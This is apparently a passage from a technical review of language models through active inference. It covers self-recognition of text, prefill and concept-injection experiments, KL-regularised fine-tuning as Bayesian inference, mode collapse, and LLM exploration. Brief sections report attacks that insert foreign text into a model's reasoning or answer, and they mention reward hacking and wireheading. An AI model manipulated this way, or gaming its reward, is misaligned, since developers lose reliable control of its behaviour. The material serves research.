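Ortega and colleagues argue that a token the model chose is best treated as a different symbol from the same token when the model observed it. Similarly, special markers in a chat model's input show where the user's and assistant's turns begin, so the model can learn to treat a word differently depending on whose turn it is in.

How much the marker helps depends on training. In supervised fine-tuning, people who looked up the answers may have written the assistant's turns. The model could then learn to trust whatever follows the marker, including its own guesses. Training on the model's own responses would make the marker more useful, because it would then introduce text the model had produced. Even then, the marker identifies a role and not an author, because a user with the right access can write the beginning of the assistant's answer,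 called a prefill, and let the model continue.

A model should use some of what it has written. When it works through a calculation, for example, later lines depend on results stored in earlier ones. But it should not treat a guess as though it came from someone who knew the answer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models respond differently to their own text. They had five models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy when it read its own answers. Because this was true of all five, one model writing unusually predictable text can't explain it. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference between its post-trained counterpart's answers and those of other models. Among post-trained models, the effect was almost absent at around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats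 at around 70 billion.

They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's own text lowered its uncertainty only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones. After that stage, the effect also appeared in the user's turn and in text with no role markers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made the effect larger.

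However, lower uncertainty does not show that a model avoids self-delusion, because the deluded model in the box game also became more certain after its own choice. Lower uncertainty could also arise because a model's own text consists mostly of tokens it considered likely, and unsurprising tokens reduce the uncertainty of its next prediction even in a base model. A more direct test would have a model guess something it couldn't know, then compare its confidence in the guess when the text attributes it to the model and when the text attributes it to an expert. A model that avoids self-delusion should become more confident only when the text attributes the guess to the expert.

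Another of their experiments shows that writing style doesn't fully explain the effect. They asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The rest of its answer had higher entropy after the open-ended request than after the request about haggis, and this held for all eight topics they tried. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The post-trained model usually settles on a topic before it starts writing, so an opening about a different topic seems to leave it less certain, even if the model originally generated that opening.

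### Can a model tell whether it meant a word?

Researchers have also asked models directly whether they wrote a given text, with mixed results, according to Lindsey's review. Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models simply picked the answer they considered best.

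Lindsey's own experiments, first released by Anthropic in 2025, come closer to testing for something like an efference copy. As described earlier, Claude models usually called a random word in their answer an accident, but often accepted it as intended if he had inserted a representation of that word into their earlier internal states. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply denied intending the word. He also asked the models to copy out the original sentence, to check that the insertion had not just replaced what they had read. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes accepted the word and then invented a reason why it had come to mind. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, might compare the word with a prediction stored before it appeared.

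One objection comes from work on a related experiment, in which Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their internal states and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such reports may show only that a model can detect something unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Both models still couldn't tell these trials from real injections when the possible answers included prompt manipulation.

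Other replications leave the question partly open. Lederman and Mahowald found that results in open models depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some ability to detect injections remained after their controls. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' answers carried information about which concept had been injected, which a general tendency to say "yes" would not produce. That finding does not rule out that models said "yes" because they detected an anomaly.

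Anomaly detection is a weaker objection to the experiment with random words, because inserting an unrelated word was just as artificial but did not have the same effect. Inserting the matching word could still have made "bread" seem likely in that context without the model representing that it had meant to say it. That would matter for claims about introspection but much less for self-delusion, since a cricket can mark its movements as its own without representing its intentions.

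### Recognising text and acting on it

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice longer insertions. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all of its side of the conversation.

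Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified unaltered text as inserted. With prompts designed to bring out the ability, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance improved detection, but it also made them misidentify more of their own text as inserted.

Detecting inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text began Claude's answer, Claude identified it as foreign but went along with it in 28% of cases. When the text was in an earlier turn, Claude returned to its usual answer without identifying the text as foreign in 28% of cases. Writing style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted Claude's preference. A model may therefore drop an inserted opinion because it prefers the other option, without recognising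 that someone else wrote the opinion.

Some apparent self-recognition relied on accidental clues. In recordings of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost all of the work, including most of its own successful attempts.

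Wang and colleagues removed such clues by replacing single assistant turns in otherwise identical conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling original turns from replacements, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

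## Does fine-tuning give a predictor preferences?

Fine-tuning gives a predictor preferences in the weak sense that it makes some responses more probable because they scored well. The standard mathematical account of this training closely resembles active inference, which also represents the outcomes an agent wants as the ones it finds probable. The two match exactly in some respects, but the resemblance weakens under the settings developers use, and it doesn't show that the trained network has a goal.

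### Reward with a penalty for change

KL-regularised reinforcement learning raises the average reward of a model's responses while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

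J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π || π0)

Here π is the trained model's probability distribution over whole responses, π0 is the reference model's distribution, and r is the reward, averaged over responses from π. The number β sets how much extra reward offsets a given departure from π0.

Without the penalty, a model would maximize its reward by always writing the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

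With the penalty, the best distribution has a simple form:

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β ln π*(x) − β ln π0(x) + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms containing π0 cancel, leaving

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*)

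Training can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as moving the model towards the target distribution π*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best distribution, β = 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
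| Best distribution, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Best distribution, β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1. At β = 1, always writing C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged reference model scores 0.40, and the best distribution scores 0.68.

The most common response in the table changes from A to C when β falls below about 1.03, even though the rewards stay the same. So how often a trained model chooses a response is a poor guide to how highly the training rewarded it.

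### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference. Imagine a judge who approves each response with a probability that depends on its reward. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the highest one zero without affecting the target, and exponentiating the results gives approval probabilities of 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an approved response is C:

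p(C | approved) = 0.1 × 1 / (0.7 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.37

This is the same 0.37 as in the table for β = 1. On this reading, the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) applies the same idea to other ways of using human feedback, including its use during pretraining.

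Dividing the objective by −β also gives a variational free energy, with approval as the observation and the response as its hidden cause. Unlike next-token loss, it has a working KL term in the usual direction, from belief to posterior. But the model itself writes the "hidden cause", so the inference isn't about the state of the world.

The evidence is also unusual because developers set its strength, by choosing β for how well the resulting model performs, whereas the strength of ordinary evidence depends on how the data came about. Halving β squares the factor by which the reward multiplies each probability, which has the same effect as counting the judge's approval twice.

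Developers could also apply the judge after training, by drawing responses from the unchanged reference model and discarding those the judge rejects. In the example, about 27% of responses would pass, and A, B and C would make up 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 of those. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the same posterior. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise distinguishes embedding a preference in a model from applying it afterwards to the model's outputs.

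When a separate judge filters a network's responses, the preference belongs to the judge, and the network remains a pure predictor. Someone who sees only the final responses can't tell filtering from fine-tuning, so a distribution that favours well-rewarded responses doesn't by itself show that the network has preferences.

### A desired outcome as a probable one

Active inference specifies preferences as a probability distribution from the start. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe this distribution as fixed in advance, because these agents generally can't learn what they should want. For each plan, the agent measures how far the outcomes it predicts are from the ones it prefers:

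risk = KL(predicted outcomes || preferred outcomes)

Risk is one part of expected free energy, and plans with lower expected free energy are more probable.

*On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes how to turn rewards into prior preferences by making highly rewarded observations more probable. Exponentiating the example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and dividing by their total gives preferred probabilities of 0.09 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.67 for C. A plan certain to produce C has a risk of −ln 0.67, or 0.41, while one certain to produce A has a risk of 2.41. An agent that considers only risk chooses the plans for A, B and C with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the agent also has a habit of choosing them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, multiplying habit by preference and rescaling gives 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, the same as the fine-tuned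 distribution.

In this simple setting, the reference model corresponds to habit and the reward to the logarithm of a preference. Lowering β makes the goal harder in the sense used by Torresan and colleagues, who call a goal hard when nearly all the preferred probability is on one state and soft when it is more spread out.

The comparison is strained partly because the preference enters in different places. Korbak and colleagues treat what the model would have written without fine-tuning as the prior and the preference as evidence, whereas active inference treats the preference as the prior. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes this as the difference between active inference and control as inference, the framework behind Korbak and colleagues' derivation. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of what will happen and adds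 a separate variable for whether the outcome is good, while active inference biases the generative model itself so that it predicts desired outcomes. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also identifies how reward enters the generative model as the main difference between the two frameworks.

A fine-tuned language model is closer to the biased model. Before fine-tuning, the 0.70 for response A was a forecast of how a text would continue. Afterwards, the 0.35 mixes that forecast with the reward, and the network has no built-in record of how much each contributed. Torresan and colleagues' agents do have such a record, because they store what they have learned about their surroundings separately from their preferences.

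### Preferring words and preferring results

A more serious problem with this comparison is that the fine-tuned distribution is over the text the model writes, whereas an active inference agent has preferences about what it will observe as a result of its actions.

In an experiment by Torresan and colleagues, agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and preferred to be in the opposite corner, but had to learn how each move changed their position. Of 256 possible four-move plans, six reached the goal. Agents with only the final goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Other agents had a preferred position for every step. When those preferences strongly favoured a single position at each step, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they kept to one route and learned less about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that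 the agents with only the final goal might cope better if something blocked a route.

KL-regularised training is more like specifying the moves. Its formula assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens and doesn't include a preferred final position. Results can still affect training through the reward. If developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests, whatever it wrote on the way to passing becomes more probable. The network might earn this reward by learning to aim for passing tests, or by learning many habits that usually lead to passing. Both get the same score under the objective if they produce the same text.

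The objective also has no counterpart to epistemic value, so a response that only reduces the model's uncertainty gets no reward unless the scoring procedure happens to give it one.

### How a weak penalty narrows the choice

Korbak and colleagues argued that the KL penalty lets a model keep the variety of its original responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this depends on the numbers. Mode collapse is when a model concentrates on one or a few of many good responses. For any two responses, the target distribution satisfies

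ln [π*(x) / π*(y)] = ln [π0(x) / π0(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)] / β

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the difference in rewards divided by β is 100. A model that solved the training problem perfectly would then make the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ (a 44-digit number) times as probable as the other, which it would in practice never write.

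Developers often train reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers, where a correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. The last term in the formula is then zero for any two correct responses, because their rewards are equal. If the reference model assigns one correct solution 15 times the probability of another, the ideal trained model does too, whatever the value of β.

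In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to produce. When they adjusted the rewards to cancel out the original model's bias, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

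The collapse went further than the formula requires. With equal rewards, the ideal model keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ended with only the less likely number can't have reached that ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers an explanation. As β approaches zero, the ideal model approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A real network can't match this ideal exactly, and a small β favours accuracy over variety among the imperfect alternatives.

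Dymetman's toy example has five answers, three of them correct. The three correct answers have ideal probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect model stays close to these proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another gives one correct answer a probability of 0.88 and is right 98% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second model scores higher on the training objective.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that narrowing can continue even when there is no more reward to gain. Its experiments used small transformers trained to find paths through a network of points. Without a KL penalty, the variety of paths kept falling after the models reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. A penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy somewhat.

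Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the direction of the KL divergence that the training implicitly minimises, as does *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the size of β and the differences in reward. Their argument is persuasive at the optimum, since a flexible enough model can match a varied target with either direction of the divergence, but less decisive for real networks, which fall short of the optimum.

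The number experiment is the most informative about preferences. The reward did not favor 1 over 2, but training exaggerated the original model's slight leaning toward 1. Someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that it prefers 1 to 2.

### Errors in the penalty itself

The formula for the optimum also assumes that training applies the KL penalty. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that popular implementations often apply something else.

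Calculating the KL divergence exactly would mean adding up a term for every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate is ln [π(x)/π0(x)] for a response x sampled from the model. Many programs add an estimate like this to the training loss and use software to calculate how to change the weights. Changing the weights affects the true divergence by changing both the probability of each response already sampled and which responses the model will sample, but the software's calculation includes only the first effect. With the simplest estimate, the resulting changes average out to zero, so the penalty adds only noise.

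A more elaborate estimate varies less from sample to sample:

ln [π(x)/π0(x)] + π0(x)/π(x) − 1

This is the version in GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Tang and Munos show that putting it in the loss does restrain the model, but by penalising KL(π0 || π) instead of KL(π || π0). The optimum then has a different form:

π(x) = β π0(x) / (λ − r(x))

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example with β = 1, λ is about 2.19, and A, B and C have probabilities of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51. The intended distribution was 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. Response B even ends up less probable than it was in the reference model, although its reward is above the reference model's average. When responses are many tokens long, programs that calculate the penalty token by token also ignore how an early token affects later ones, so even this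 formula is only a guide.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the consequences by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They compared adding each estimate to the loss with subtracting it from the reward:

| Estimate | Where the program applies it | Correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Reward | Yes | Stable |
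| Simple | Loss | No | Unstable |
| Lower-variance | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| Lower-variance | Loss | No | Stable |

The correct version also gave better results on mathematics and unrelated science questions. Bayesian inference therefore accurately describes what the objective specifies, but not what training does in some widely used programs.

### What is the prior without a penalty?

Some developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out. According to Dymetman, they argue that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, which may need to differ a lot from anything the original model would write. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, cite several methods without the penalty, but report that removing it can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend.

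When β is zero, the reference model disappears from the objective, so Bayes' rule no longer picks out a posterior. With right-or-wrong rewards, every distribution that gives only correct answers gets the same maximum score, whether it keeps all the original variety or always gives the same answer.

The original model still matters, because training starts from it and can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose that one correct response has an original probability of one in a billion. If developers sample a million responses, there is about a 0.1% chance that it will appear at all. In an exact Bayesian calculation, by contrast, if every other response were wrong, a β of 0.01 would multiply this response's odds by e¹⁰⁰ and make it almost certain. Enough evidence can overcome the prior in the formula, but in practice the original model also determines which evidence the training collects.

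Training can reach unlikely responses gradually, since each update changes what the model writes next. Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in the path-finding experiments to this kind of exploration, which found correct paths missing from the original training data. But the result then depends on the number of samples, the size of the updates and when training stops, none of which appears in the formula for π*.

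Lee and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reference instead. They multiply the reference probability of each response by a factor q, chosen to encourage paths the model rarely explores, for example by favouring points where many continuations seem possible. The target becomes

π*(x) ∝ q(x) × π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. But a prior that researchers redesign to improve results is no longer a record of what the model believed beforehand.

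It also shows that the line between prior and preference is partly arbitrary. At β = 1, doubling the reference probability of response C has the same effect as adding 0.69 to its reward. Either change gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.54. The final distribution doesn't show whether the extra probability came from a stronger expectation or a stronger preference. Brette's complaint that active inference renames goals as predictions applies here, and predictions could equally be renamed as goals.

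### Would the preferences be stable?

One reason to talk about preferences is that they should explain choices in many situations. A person who prefers tea to coffee should usually choose tea, however the waiter phrases the question.

KL-regularised training doesn't guarantee consistent choices across different wordings of a prompt, even when it works perfectly. Suppose one option always earns a reward 1 higher than another, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. If one wording makes the reference model equally likely to choose either option, the trained model chooses the better one 73% of the time. If another wording makes the reference model choose the worse option 90% of the time, the trained model chooses the better one only 23% of the time, although the difference in reward is the same. With β = 0.1, the trained model would choose the better option almost every time under either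 wording, so a weak penalty can make choices more consistent as well as less varied.

This suggests a better test of stability than counting choices. Researchers could calculate the logarithm of the odds between two options in the trained model and subtract the reference model's value. In the example, the difference is 1 under both wordings, although the choices look contradictory. If the difference varied widely between wordings in a real model, a single preference plus the reference model's existing tendencies couldn't explain its choices.

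The behavioural evidence is thinner. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used harmless preferences in their experiments on inserted text, and these stayed stable when the wording changed. But the researchers chose the questions for this stability, so the experiments can't show how common it is. Claude resisted some insertions and went along with others, which doesn't settle the matter either. A fixed preference could produce both reactions, because once an answer has started in one direction, a consistent continuation becomes much more likely under the reference model.

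The formula also covers only the prompts that developers used in training. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network generalises, and two networks that respond identically in training could behave completely differently on an unfamiliar task.

### Selecting behaviour without installing a goal

On a rival reading, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computation produced a response, and is never something the model wants. Training selects a way of behaving without installing a goal. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* takes this view and considers a network that can earn 10 for eating pizza or 100 for wireheading (triggering its own reward signal directly). Under the post's proposed training rule, an action stops gaining strength once the network's predictions of future value agree with one another. A network that tried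 wireheading therefore wouldn't necessarily end up only wireheading, despite the larger reward. If so, the same rewards can produce different behaviour under different training rules, and knowing the reward isn't enough to know what the network will pursue.

A proof by Wang, Shen and colleagues supports this reading. They show that the basic form of reinforcement learning has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, provided that correct responses get a reward of 1, incorrect ones get 0 and there is no KL penalty. The reward determines which responses are kept, and the model then learns to predict them, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. If training on other people's correct responses doesn't give a network a goal, it isn't obvious why training on its own would.

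The argument shows that this training can work without a goal, but a goal could still develop. Evolution also worked by selection, and it produced animals that pursue food and safety. A network trained on thousands of varied tasks may do better by representing the result it needs and working out how to reach it than by storing a separate habit for each task. To find out whether this happens, we would have to study the network's internal workings and its behaviour in new situations, because we can't tell from the training objective.

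Someone could change the preferred corner of the agents in the grid without changing what they had learned about the grid, and they would start planning routes to the new corner. A language model is not designed with a separate preference distribution. If researchers could edit an internal state so that the model pursued a different result, even in situations unlike its training, while its knowledge stayed the same, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had given it a preference in the sense active inference requires.

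## Do language-model agents seek information as active inference predicts?

Language-model agents seek information in some of the ways active inference predicts, but the evidence doesn't favour active inference over other explanations. Newer models explore more deliberately than older ones and ask better questions. They still tend to ask more questions than they need, and some repeat what already works instead of learning something new. Most experiments also leave out an important part of the prediction, that an agent should stop asking when the next answer isn't worth the effort of getting it.

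### What expected free energy predicts

An active inference agent favours actions with low expected free energy. Write x for whatever the agent is uncertain about, o for the outcome it would observe after an action, and p*(o) for its prior preferences. Then

expected free energy = E[−ln p*(o)] − expected information gain

where E means an average over the agent's predictions. The average of −ln p*(o) is small when the action is likely to bring about preferred outcomes. The expected information gain is the action's epistemic value, or how much the agent expects the outcome to change its belief about x:

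information gain = H(o) − E[H(o | x)]

Here H(o) is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and H(o | x) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew x. An outcome is informative if the agent can't predict it now but could if it knew x. A fair coin toss would be unpredictable even if the agent knew x, so watching one has no epistemic value.

The expected free energy above is consistent with the formula for risk in the discussion of fine-tuning. Risk, KL(predicted || preferred), equals E[−ln p*(o)] − H(o). Adding E[H(o | x)], which the active inference literature calls ambiguity, gives the expected free energy.

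Suppose an agent has to identify one of eight equally likely candidates by asking yes-or-no questions, and the answers are always true. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A question that separates four candidates from the other four leaves four whatever the answer, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it yields 1 bit. Asking "Is it candidate 1?" settles the matter one time in eight but otherwise leaves seven candidates:

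expected gain = 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × (3 − log₂ 7) = 0.54 bits

Questions also cost time, money or a user's patience. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, work out when one is worth asking. If the agent has no preference among the possible answers, it should ask when

information gain > λ × cost

where λ converts the cost into bits. At a price of 0.6 bits, the agent should ask the question that splits the candidates evenly but not "Is it candidate 1?"

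Whether the agent should ask a question depends on its uncertainty as well as the penalty for asking. With two candidates left, a decisive answer yields 1 bit if they are equally likely, 0.47 bits if the agent is already 90% sure, and 0.08 bits if it is 99% sure. If the penalty is 0.3 bits, the agent should ask in the first two cases and act without asking in the third. A full test would vary uncertainty and the penalty separately, and check whether the agent seeks more information when it is less certain and less when the penalty is higher.

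### Choosing among uncertain rewards

Many experiments on exploration use bandit problems, like the slot machines that Ortega and colleagues simulated. An agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It can exploit the option that has given the best rewards so far, or explore one it knows less about.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) gave language models such problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* Harris and Slivkins (2025) report in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* that these models largely failed when the prompt listed every past choice and reward, but could succeed when it summarised them.

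Part of that failure was unrelated to exploration. Harris and Slivkins gave models a history of rewards from five options and asked them to choose the one with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories, whereas GPT-5-mini was right every time. An older model that stuck with a bad option may therefore have misjudged which option was best. But on harder problems, in which the best option depended on changing circumstances, a simple linear regression beat even GPT-5.2.

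In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a clearer failure to explore in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Given ten options and fifty choices, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the options on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. The models usually stopped trying new options after about ten choices and kept to the best of those they had tried. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

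The largest model explored too little even when it had worked out what to do. Schmied and colleagues asked it to follow the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which scores each option by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for options the agent has tried less often. The model identified the option with the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

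Trying many options is not always a response to uncertainty, because an agent that chooses at random will also try many. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated the two by fitting a formula to the choices of people and models:

probability of choosing option k ∝ exp(β × [estimated reward + φ × uncertainty + ρ × repeat])

A low β means more random choices. A positive φ means directed exploration, in which uncertainty makes an option more attractive. With a φ of 0.88, about the human value in the harder of the two tasks, an option whose average reward is uncertain by 5 points is as attractive as if its average were 4.4 points higher. The last term allows for a habit of repeating the previous choice.

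In the easier task, 45 people chose between two options with fixed average rewards. Ordinary versions of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than people and explored less in response to uncertainty. Asking these models to think aloud increased this second kind of exploration, called directed exploration, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini exceeded the human level of it when set to reason at length.

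In the harder task, 31 people chose among four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. Agents therefore had to recheck neglected options in case they had improved. Reasoning generally helped the models here too, but they still did much less directed exploration than people. For some models φ was negative, meaning they avoided the options they knew least about. People also lost less reward than the models or the standard bandit algorithms.

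Active inference predicts directed exploration, but directed exploration is weak evidence for the theory. Zhang and colleagues also found a large positive φ when they fitted their formula to the choices of UCB, an algorithm that has no prior preferences and doesn't calculate expected free energy.

Low reward is also an unreliable sign of poor exploration. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, divide the reward an agent misses into two parts:

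missed reward = loss from missing information + loss from not using known information

The loss from missing information is the best possible total minus what a perfect planner could earn using only what the agent has discovered. In one example, the best possible total is 15, and the agent earns 9, the most its knowledge allows. It then spends a round exploring and earns only 3, but discovers a route that would let the planner earn 12. The total missed reward rises from 6 to 12, but the part due to missing information falls from 6 to 3.

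Grams and colleagues used this method in mazes and grids of rooms with hidden rewards. Most of the models explored poorly, and they covered less of the space when exploring it required longer plans. Models with better reasoning tended to explore better. Models may therefore sometimes fail to explore because they can't plan a route to the information.

### Discovery without a set target

A bandit problem gives the agent a set of options and a definition of success. In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide what is worth finding out.

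*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
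| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Pan and colleagues compared two possible reasons for choosing an element: uncertainty, measured by how rarely the player had used it, and empowerment, or how many new elements it could lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The older models mostly chose elements they had rarely used, while people also considered empowerment. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, gave empowerment even more weight than people did.

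Although the older models followed uncertainty, they weren't necessarily the closest to active inference, because trying rarely used elements doesn't always provide much information. A random combination has about a 1.3% chance of working, so trying it yields only about 0.1 bits on average. If general knowledge suggests that a combination has a 50% chance, trying it yields at least 1 bit. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore use what it knew about the elements to choose plausible combinations. Language models can be good at this kind of selection. Harris and Slivkins found that they helped to explore large sets of films or possible paper titles by suggesting a few promising candidates.

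Pan and colleagues suggest that older models choose too early in their internal processing. In the larger Llama model, the activity that best predicted the model's choices was at layer 1, while activity related to uncertainty was strongest at layer 2 and activity related to empowerment at layer 72. This evidence is mainly correlational, although suppressing the feature most closely related to empowerment made the model rely on empowerment even less.

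In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let 175 people and five language models choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, participants chose one of six potions to brew, then guessed its ingredients and their order. A correct recipe always worked, so repeating one yielded no new information. Afterwards, participants took a surprise test on all six potions.

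People brewed the potion they had chosen in 40% of the learning rounds, and averaged 64% on the potions from those rounds in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while learning but did worse in the test, because they kept returning to recipes they knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned almost every recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment. When it reasoned step by step, its performance still dropped in the test, but by less. The overall conclusions also held when GPT-5.4 played on the same kind of screen as people.

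An active inference agent values information but may still repeat a known recipe. Suppose it gives success a preferred probability of 0.9 and failure 0.1, and considers only its next attempt. A known recipe then has an expected free energy of 0.15 bits. A new two-ingredient recipe has a 1 in 12 chance of working, so its average −log₂ p*(o) is 3.06 bits, and subtracting an information gain of 0.41 leaves 2.64. The known recipe has the lower score, so the agent will usually repeat it. If the agent is indifferent between success and failure, the known recipe scores 1 and the new one 0.59, so it will usually explore.

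Active inference can therefore fit the behaviour of both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by assuming that they have different preferences. To predict their behaviour, we would need to measure those preferences independently before the game. Nobody told the players to learn all the recipes, so their instructions don't provide that measure.

### Asking questions

Researchers can test information-seeking more exactly with questions, because they can calculate how much information each question should yield. Dutta and colleagues built a version of Twenty Questions in which the answers came from a table. Some tables listed 25 or 100 places, cars or animals with yes-or-no attributes, and others listed up to 300 abstract objects with attributes such as colour and shape. Seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, had to identify a hidden item by asking about one attribute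 at a time.

The models steadily narrowed the candidates but asked more questions than an optimal planner, which calculated the smallest average number of questions needed. The cost of a set of candidates C is

cost(C) = 1 + the average cost of the sets that the answers could leave

for the best available question, and zero once no question can narrow the set further. The planner works backwards through all the sets that could arise.

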